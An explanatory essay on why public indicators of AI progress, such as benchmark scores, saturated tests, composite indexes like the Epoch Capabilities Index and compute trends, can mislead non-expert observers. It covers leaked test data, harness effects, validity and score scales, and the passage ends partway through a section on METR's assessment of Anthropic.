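# Which public indicators of AI progress mislead non-expert observers

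## What public indicators of AI progress are and how one can mislead

A public indicator of AI progress is any published number or event that people take as a sign of how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. Examples include test scores, model rankings, the computing power used for a new system, prices, victories in famous contests, user numbers and revenue. Most people who follow AI learn about its progress mainly through these indicators, including some who make consequential decisions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) observes that model rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of standard AI tests, reports that the European Union's AI Act relies on such tests to identify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

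The naive reading of an indicator, which takes its level or slope as the level or slope of AI ability, can be badly wrong. A score can double without ability doubling, and a curve can flatten while progress continues. To see why, one needs to know roughly how an AI model gets a score.

### How a model is made, used and tested

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training sets the strength of each connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the network huge amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example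 by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The total arithmetic used to make a model is its training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

Using the finished model takes further computation, called inference-time compute. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies commonly price its use by the token. Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens and often gives better answers. The same model can therefore perform differently depending on how much reasoning its user pays for.

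A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check its fix. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

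A model on its own only produces text. To open files, run programs or retry after an error, it needs a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, instructions and memory and sets how many attempts the model gets. Every score on a benchmark like this one therefore measures the model and harness together, though headlines usually name only the model.

### Inputs, test results and outcomes

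Public indicators fall into three groups: inputs, test results and outcomes. Inputs are the training compute and money that developers put in, along with the price of using a model, which roughly indicates what it costs to run. Test results include single benchmark scores, leaderboards that rank models, and composite indexes, which estimate one number from many benchmarks. They also include the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Outcomes are what happens once people use the models: famous feats, user numbers, revenue and effects on jobs.

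The groups differ in how directly they reflect ability. Inputs go into building a model, before its ability can be measured, and outsiders often have to estimate them because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models. Test results sample ability directly, but under artificial conditions. Real-world outcomes depend on ability but also on marketing, price, law and habit, so a product can gain millions of users simply because it became free.

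### The naive reading as an argument

Suppose the best score on some benchmark rises from 40% to 80% in a year, and a newspaper reports that AI has become twice as good. For the naive reading to hold across the whole range of indicators, these premises would have to be true:

1. The score reflects ability, and not leaked answers or cheating.
2. The scale has room left at the top, and its steps are equal, so that ten points mean the same amount of progress anywhere on it.
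3. Each point on the trend comes from a measurement under like conditions.
4. Inputs convert to ability at a fixed rate.
5. The test resembles the work that people care about.

If these premises all held, an indicator's level would show how capable AI is, and its slope would show how fast AI is improving. No single indicator needs every premise. A benchmark score doesn't require inputs to convert into ability at a fixed rate, while a chart of training compute depends almost entirely on that premise. An indicator misleads when a premise it needs is false, and it can then overstate or understate progress.

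Flaws in SWE-bench Verified pushed scores both up and down. Its problems and solutions were public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Such exposure inflates scores. But OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models had failed to solve reliably, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests rejected working repairs because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. A model relying on skill alone would therefore be able to solve only roughly 84% of the benchmark. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which an observer could mistake for a slowdown in AI when it partly reflected the limits of the test. The two errors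 also do not cancel neatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

A benchmark's scale can mislead even when no test questions have leaked. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its maximum, and it can then no longer measure their improvement. Even below that maximum, most scores lack natural units, as *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out, so a bend in a curve may come from the choice of questions rather than a change in the pace of progress.

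Test conditions vary more than published charts suggest. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, reports that switching the harness alone makes a difference on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Computing resources also affect results. The AI company Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of agent tasks, under six different resource allowances. With the same model, harness and tasks, success rates rose with the allowance. If newer models get better harnesses, the slope of a chart exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. Using the same plain harness for every model makes comparison fairer but can understate what the best commercial products achieve. Conditions can also change within a single trustworthy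 source. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carries a notice that the organisation significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026, so a comparison across that date is safe only if Epoch AI has retested the older models.

Measures of inputs such as computing power can mislead because the same input doesn't always produce the same progress. Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed amount of compute would after two years do the work that once took nine times as much, and a compute chart would show a flat line despite considerable progress. A steep line can also overstate progress, because ten times the compute does not necessarily produce ten times the ability.

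A test that differs too much from the work it is meant to represent can also make a model look better or worse than it is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives an example of each. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams may get credit for a doctor's expertise, although exams are a small part of what doctors do. A model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks a complicated formatting rule loses the mark.

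### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists developed terms for these difficulties long ago because they had to test things like intelligence and personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an AI model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance outside the test.

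A driving theory test shows the difference. Multiple-choice questions about road signs and stopping distances may have high construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the rules, but they have very little as a measure of driving skill, since the candidate never drives a car. Whether the score predicts safe driving is a separate question, which can be answered only by following candidates for some years and counting their accidents. The score might predict safe driving quite well without measuring driving skill at all, if careful people both study harder and drive more cautiously. But that link would weaken once driving schools drilled every pupil on the exact questions, because scores would rise without the roads becoming safer.

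An AI benchmark's label may not describe what the benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If the benchmarks measured "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Safety benchmarks with the same label frequently ranked models differently. The rankings from one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A headline that a model has improved at "reasoning" may therefore describe a general improvement rather than one specific to reasoning.

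That still leaves a general improvement, and the agreement among benchmarks is informative. On a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of twelve benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four of the twelve were meant to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools, but they did not form a statistically distinct group. However, describing the models along several dimensions predicted scores on those four slightly better than a single general index did, at least with the best-fitting type of forecasting method. Whether these four benchmarks measure something distinct therefore depends on the test of validity. Zhu also predicted benchmarks only from other benchmarks on the leaderboard, so the forecasts cannot show how well any benchmark predicts actual work.

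*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. Benchmark scores most clearly predicted performance on two of the eight tasks, one on characters who hold false beliefs and one on whether events are physically plausible. They predicted performance on sarcasm poorly. Repaired versions of the benchmarks, with faulty questions removed or reworded, predicted no better than the originals. The models were fairly small and from older families, and some of the eight tasks had only a few dozen questions, so the result is a reason not to assume that benchmarks predict performance on other tasks, but weaker evidence about frontier models.

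### How well researchers build their benchmarks

Before the present generation of models, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that famous benchmarks should not be read as measures of general ability, because their contents are arbitrary and limited. The title refers to a children's book in which a puppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but finds arbitrary rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. The makers of GLUE, a suite of tests for "general" language understanding, chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, partly on grounds such as licensing. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drew 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. The paper also cites the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's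 point about averages, that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone who intends to eat a mushroom wants at least 99%.

They proposed keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and dropping the claim to generality. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard defence that nobody can test a system on every possible input, so a sufficiently representative set of examples has to stand in for the rest. The two sides disagree about whether benchmarks are representative enough. Zhu's correlations somewhat support the defence, because benchmarks as arbitrary as the rooms of that museum would be unlikely to rank models so similarly. But about half of the variation in the general factor behind those scores is associated with release date, so the rankings may agree partly because newer models are better at most things.

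Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked on a large scale how carefully researchers choose their examples in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model screened out most of the rest, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper: what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers picked and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

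About 22% of the papers never defined what they set out to measure. When papers did give a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". The Oxford Internet Institute's press release puts the share without clear definitions at around half, which is closer to the figure for contested definitions than to the figure for missing ones. Slightly over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on examples chosen because they were easy to obtain.

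Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. The omission matters because many benchmarks are small. GPQA Diamond, a widely quoted set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. If a model gets 77% right in a single run, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. When Epoch AI varied the wording of the instructions and a setting that controls randomness, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant, though gaps of that size between rival models can easily make news.

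Predictive validity fared worst. The reviewers recorded only 23 cases in which a benchmark's makers compared its results with those from a more realistic setting, for instance by comparing a medical model's exam answers with its performance in supporting doctors. They judged another 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves. These judgements are inexact, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also excluded tests that AI companies release without formal peer review and everything published after 2024, so its percentages describe academic practice better than they describe the benchmarks in this year's product announcements.

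## Benchmark saturation: when scores reach the top of a test

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is a clear case of saturation. When the collection it comes from appeared in March 2021, the best score its makers reported was 6.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-2. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five later models that scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500. Only five questions separate first place from fifth, and a model far better at mathematics could answer at most four more than the leader.

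### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the test's maximum. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. LiveBench, whose questions are regularly updated, had stagnated when the researchers examined it, with the top five models about one point apart at roughly 79%. Stagnation may come from a weakness that current models share, from random noise or from faults in the test. As an example of stagnation that ended, Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides on the same study, cite the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, where scores stayed close together until developers found a better way to build models.

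Neither condition refers to human performance. Suppose human experts average 70% on a long exam and five models score 75%, 80%, 84%, 88% and 93%. All five beat the human average, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them clearly. Models can also have nearly the same scores while all are below the human average. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition partly because researchers often lack them or measure them inconsistently.

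Saturation doesn't establish that models have mastered a task. A cluster of scores near the ceiling is good evidence that models can do the work if the benchmark is valid and covers its subject well, but a benchmark that covers only the easier part of the subject leaves the harder part untested.

The ceiling may be below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 25 of 500 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Another model at 93% appears to have seven points left to gain but has about two. A score of 97% would be a warning sign, since the model must have matched at least ten wrong keys, whether through luck, the same mistakes the question writers made, or exposure to the key. Faulty automatic tests lower the ceiling in the same way, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

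To find a test's true ceiling, someone has to check every question, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in. Organisations that do check find errors. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, corrected mistakes and ambiguities in one of its benchmarks' answer keys. It also changed how it grades a programming benchmark so that slow but correct code no longer fails.

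### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn closeness at the top into a number. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here m is the effective number of questions. The saturation index is then

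S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie exactly, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows beyond the noise, S falls quickly towards 0. The researchers label values from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and values above 0.9 "very high", and count both as saturated.

The choice of m matters a great deal. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and if m were the real number of questions, the largest would almost never count as saturated. The researchers therefore set m to the square root of that number, so a benchmark of 400 questions has an m of 20. The table shows the result for such a benchmark when the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%, alongside the results from two extreme settings, one that ignores the length of the test and one that uses it in full.

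| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (length ignored) | 38.3 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 (square root, the study's choice) | 8.6 points | 0.47 | 0.80 | High |
| 400 (full length) | 1.9 points | 2.09 | 0.01 | Low |

An ordinary significance test would use all 400 questions. R would then be just above 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, so a statistician would conclude that the first model is better than the fifth. Under the square-root setting, the same two models count as almost indistinguishable. This choice affects even MATH-500, whose index is 0.92 in the study but would be about 0.14, or "low", with all 500 questions counted.

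When the researchers switched from the square root to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. When they ignored length, 23.3% did, and when they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, and most labels that changed moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but it is weak evidence for any exact count of saturated ones.

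The formula also ignores how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, where scores have stalled at about 79%, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's. A list of benchmarks with high index values will therefore include some where scores have stalled and others that models have nearly completed.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The researchers applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most taken from the reports that major AI developers publish with their models. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

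Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, having lost much of their power to separate the best models. The share was 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend with age is not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a statistical model that considered many properties together. The link with the number of questions is partly built in, because the formula gives a longer test a lower index for the same scores.

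Age complicates several of the other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old against 49. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones, which were older too. The study reports lower saturation for expert-written tests of comparable age, but it still treats age as a confounder. Careful writing by experts probably helps, but the evidence is only suggestive.

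Benchmarks with public test data were similar in age to those with hidden test data, and benchmarks with questions built from templates were similar in age to those with other questions. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in saturation. The study is inconsistent about multiple-choice and open-ended formats, because it lists them among the comparisons confounded by age, but its own check found no significant age difference between them. The two formats saturated about equally.

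Only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test data, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of hiding it. There is still good reason to expect hidden tests to saturate, because even if models can't memorise the answers, developers can build models good enough to work them out.

### Flat lines and full scores

Saturation can lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to read a flat line as stalled progress. A chart of the best MATH-500 score would show almost no movement after models reached 99%, even though AI has since assisted with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The chart can't show how much progress it misses, because a test with four questions left gives the same score to a slightly better model and a vastly better one.

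The other mistake is to read a full score as mastery of a field. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google describe a test built from questions that people find easy. They report that the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants. An average can also hide a topic on which a model does badly, if few of the questions cover it.

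A saturated test still provides some information. Models often give different answers when a tester rewords a question or changes a minor setting, but Akhtar and colleagues cite research showing that they are much less sensitive to such changes on saturated benchmarks. A score of 99% is better evidence than a score of 70% that a model will perform dependably on similar questions. Non-expert observers go wrong when they extend the result from those questions to everything the benchmark's name suggests.

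### Humanity's Last Exam

One benchmark has supported both mistakes within two years. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring near the top of earlier academic tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) noted in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They intended their test to be the last broad academic exam with closed-ended questions. It has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, competing for a prize pool of $500,000.

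The best model in the 2025 paper scored 8% on the new exam. An observer could then have cited MMLU to argue that AI had nearly mastered academic knowledge, or the new exam to argue that it had barely begun. Both tests were given to the same generation of models, but their questions differed in difficulty.

Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%. That is a rise of 66 points in under two years, though some of it may be due to the tools that Fable 5.2 could use during the test. The remaining 26 points may not all be attainable, since any errors in the answer key would put the ceiling below 100%. The exam is also a poor guide to research on unsolved problems, because its questions have definite answers that their writers already knew.

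Around the end of 2025, the exam still separated the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues found a gap of 11.4 points between first and fifth place and rated the exam's saturation "low", with an index of 0.22. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, on 29 January 2026. Nine months later, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam in its composite index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the same two makers (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026).

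HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and Artificial Analysis runs it without giving models tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so Opus 5.5's whole lead came from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Someone who saw only the overall scores would miss this, and would also miss that the reasoning half is closer to saturation.

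### Why harder tests make scores seem to fall

When the publisher of a composite index replaces saturated benchmarks with harder ones, the same models score lower. Artificial Analysis did this in January 2026 with version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On a chart that joined the two versions, AI would appear to have suddenly lost nearly a third of its ability. VentureBeat described the change as a recalibration to make room for future improvement, because the older tests could no longer separate the leading models.

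The new version also led to a different misreading. GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 48, and a syndicated article by TokenRing (2026) announced a historic "frontier plateau". But close scores show only where the three companies stood relative to each other on that date. All three could still be improving quickly, and a scale introduced that same week could not yet show a trend.

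Changing the tests can also widen or narrow the gaps between models. With version 5, in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer makes available for download) grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weight models had fallen further behind. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on both version 4.3.2 and version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* page, while the best open-weight score fell from about 55 to 46. But the change of tests is enough to explain that drop.

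CritPt v2, one component of version 5, is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts and scored models on the other 40, where GPT-6 Astra got 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 61%. If both models also solved the 30 easier problems every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap would then be about 6 points instead of 11, with no change in what either model can do. Neither gap is the true one, because its size depends on how many problems that every leading model can solve are left in the test.

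Readers can therefore safely compare composite scores on a chart only within one version of the index. Even then, the publisher may have updated the results for individual models, so the researcher Sebastian Raschka records the date when he copies scores from Artificial Analysis. The company has also launched a separate Progress Index, which is meant to track ability over time on one continuous scale.

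### Outgrown tests of hacking ability

When models reach the top of a test, regulators can lose information they need to make decisions. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a hacking test. Once every new model scores 98%, they all face the same requirement, including one that is far more dangerous than its predecessors. The regulator knows that each model has at least the ability the test covers, but not how much more it has.

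Tests of hacking ability became more or less saturated in 2026. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Axios reporting to describe how models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overtook older tests made up of narrow puzzles, such as scripted break-ins or searches for known bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public test of this kind within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless". Slater's firm sells attack simulations and so benefits if customers distrust standard tests, but his account is consistent with Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which Constantin quotes as warning that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

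United States government agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. If agreeing on the process takes months, its tests may already be saturated when it begins. Akhtar and Reuel argue that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often cannot revise them as fast as the tests become outdated. They consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark also has known faults, because high scores then create false confidence that the question is settled.

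Without useful public tests, outsiders depend more on what developers choose to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded two of the company's earlier models on every cyber evaluation in the document, and that the company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Those results come from Anthropic's internal suite and may well be accurate, but to check them independently, a regulator would need a public benchmark that models have not yet saturated.

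Companies have begun to build replacements for saturated benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index with an alliance of partners including IBM and Nvidia. The index combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. It tests defence, which is only part of what a regulator worried about attacks needs to know about. Finding a flaw is a step towards exploiting it, but a good score would not show whether a model could break into a network that people are actively guarding.

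## Why equal gains in score are not equal gains in ability

A benchmark that is far from saturated can still mislead about the pace of progress. Its top score might rise ten points one year and almost forty the next, even though the models improved equally in both. This is the Y-axis problem, and it arises because most benchmark scores have no natural unit.

### Rankings and measurements

Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which mineral scratches which. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but diamond is several times as hard as corundum. The scale puts minerals in the right order, but its steps are not equal in size, unlike the centimetres on a ruler.

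The percentage of questions solved usually ranks models without measuring the gaps between them, just as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. A model that solves 50% of a benchmark is probably better at that kind of task than one that solves 30%. But the gain in ability from 30% to 50% may not be the same as the gain from 50% to 70%, because the benchmark may have many questions at one level of difficulty and few at another.

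FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has 300 problems sorted into tiers of difficulty. A model that solves 150 of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score rises from 30% to 50%, models have solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made them better at mathematics in general, or they may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so an observer would have to look at the problems to tell which had happened.

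Even ranking models by total score can mislead. Suppose one model solves 40% of the problems in the easier tiers and 20% in the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%. The second may well have the higher total, but it is not obvious which is better at mathematics.

Some measures have natural units. A few estimate a quantity that exists outside the test, such as the hours a worker saves by using AI, the profit an AI agent makes, or the time horizon. Even with a natural unit, measurement can be hard, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Other units come from the activity itself. In chess, a 100-point lead in Elo rating implies an expected score of about 64% anywhere on the scale. We can also put some trust in a benchmark's scale if its makers sample tasks systematically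 from a defined body of work, though few do.

### The same progress on three tests

Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, from −2 to 2. Its chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (ability − difficulty)))

Every question on the first test has a difficulty of 0. The second test has seven equal groups of questions, with difficulties of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Half the questions on the third test have a difficulty of −2 and half have 2.

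| Year | Ability | All questions equally hard | Difficulties evenly spread | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2% | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 12% | 36% | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 64% | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 78% | 75% |

On the first test, progress seems to speed up sharply in the second year and stall in the fourth. The second test shows a steady gain of 14 points a year. On the third, progress appears to stall for two years and then recover. All three tests rank the five years in the same order, but the periods of fast and slow progress differ from test to test.

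Anyone who knew how difficult the questions were could correct the distortion. On the first test, for instance, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) rises in equal steps: −4, −2, 0, 2, 4. On real benchmarks the difficulties aren't known, so researchers have to estimate difficulty and ability together.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

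The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the formula gives a predicted score of 50%. The slope α_b is larger when a benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

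Models that have no test in common can be compared through other models that took several tests. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder test have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its ability at about 2, and 12% on the hard one, which puts that test's difficulty at about 4. If model C scores 50% on the hard test, its ability is about 4 on the same scale as A's. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

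The method deals with ceilings because a harder benchmark is added with a higher difficulty and doesn't lower every model's score, unlike when Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in its index. It also allows comparisons over several years. The trend does not depend on a few tests. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the best models' yearly gain had a median of 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

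The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 scores between a third and a half higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Sonnet. Epoch AI's published index shifts and stretches that scale, so GPT-5 scores about 150 and Sonnet about 130, a difference of 15%. Neither figure measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both depend on where zero is set. Comparing differences is safer, and the ratio of one year's gain to another's stays the same whatever zero and unit are chosen.

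### What the index cannot repair

An index reflects the biases of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Researchers also tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time, which may concentrate the collection's questions around those models' level.

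Averaging over more tests helps only if their errors are independent. Twenty benchmarks that reward the same skills may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. There may be a general factor of ability, somewhat like IQ in humans, or companies may work on every domain separately before each release, for example by buying training data for each. If the second explanation is right, a faster rise in an index could mean that companies are putting more effort into the kinds of task it contains, with less benefit elsewhere.

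A single number also hides which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

The hardest problem is that ability has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped formula with one in which the score rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 0% or 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. Under the S-shaped formula, going from 50% to 88% on a test is the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 98%, but under the straight-line formula the first gain is almost four times the second. Combining tests reduces the problem, because a harder test usually covers the range of ability where scores on an easier one level off, but the unit still depends partly on an assumption that cannot be tested with the scores. Epoch AI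 has suggested an economic unit, such as the revenue that one more point at the frontier brings in, but only as a hope.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI has used the ECI to argue that progress accelerated. It estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, although the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis divides the data at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In that analysis, scores have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without such training. The rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first analysis and 2.3 in the second, so the size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst divides the data and which models go on each side.

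Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding check. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well each predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish the exact rate.

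WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have trained models hardest. Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

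### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported a second speed-up. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Their main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which includes models the company has not released.

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical noise within one method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

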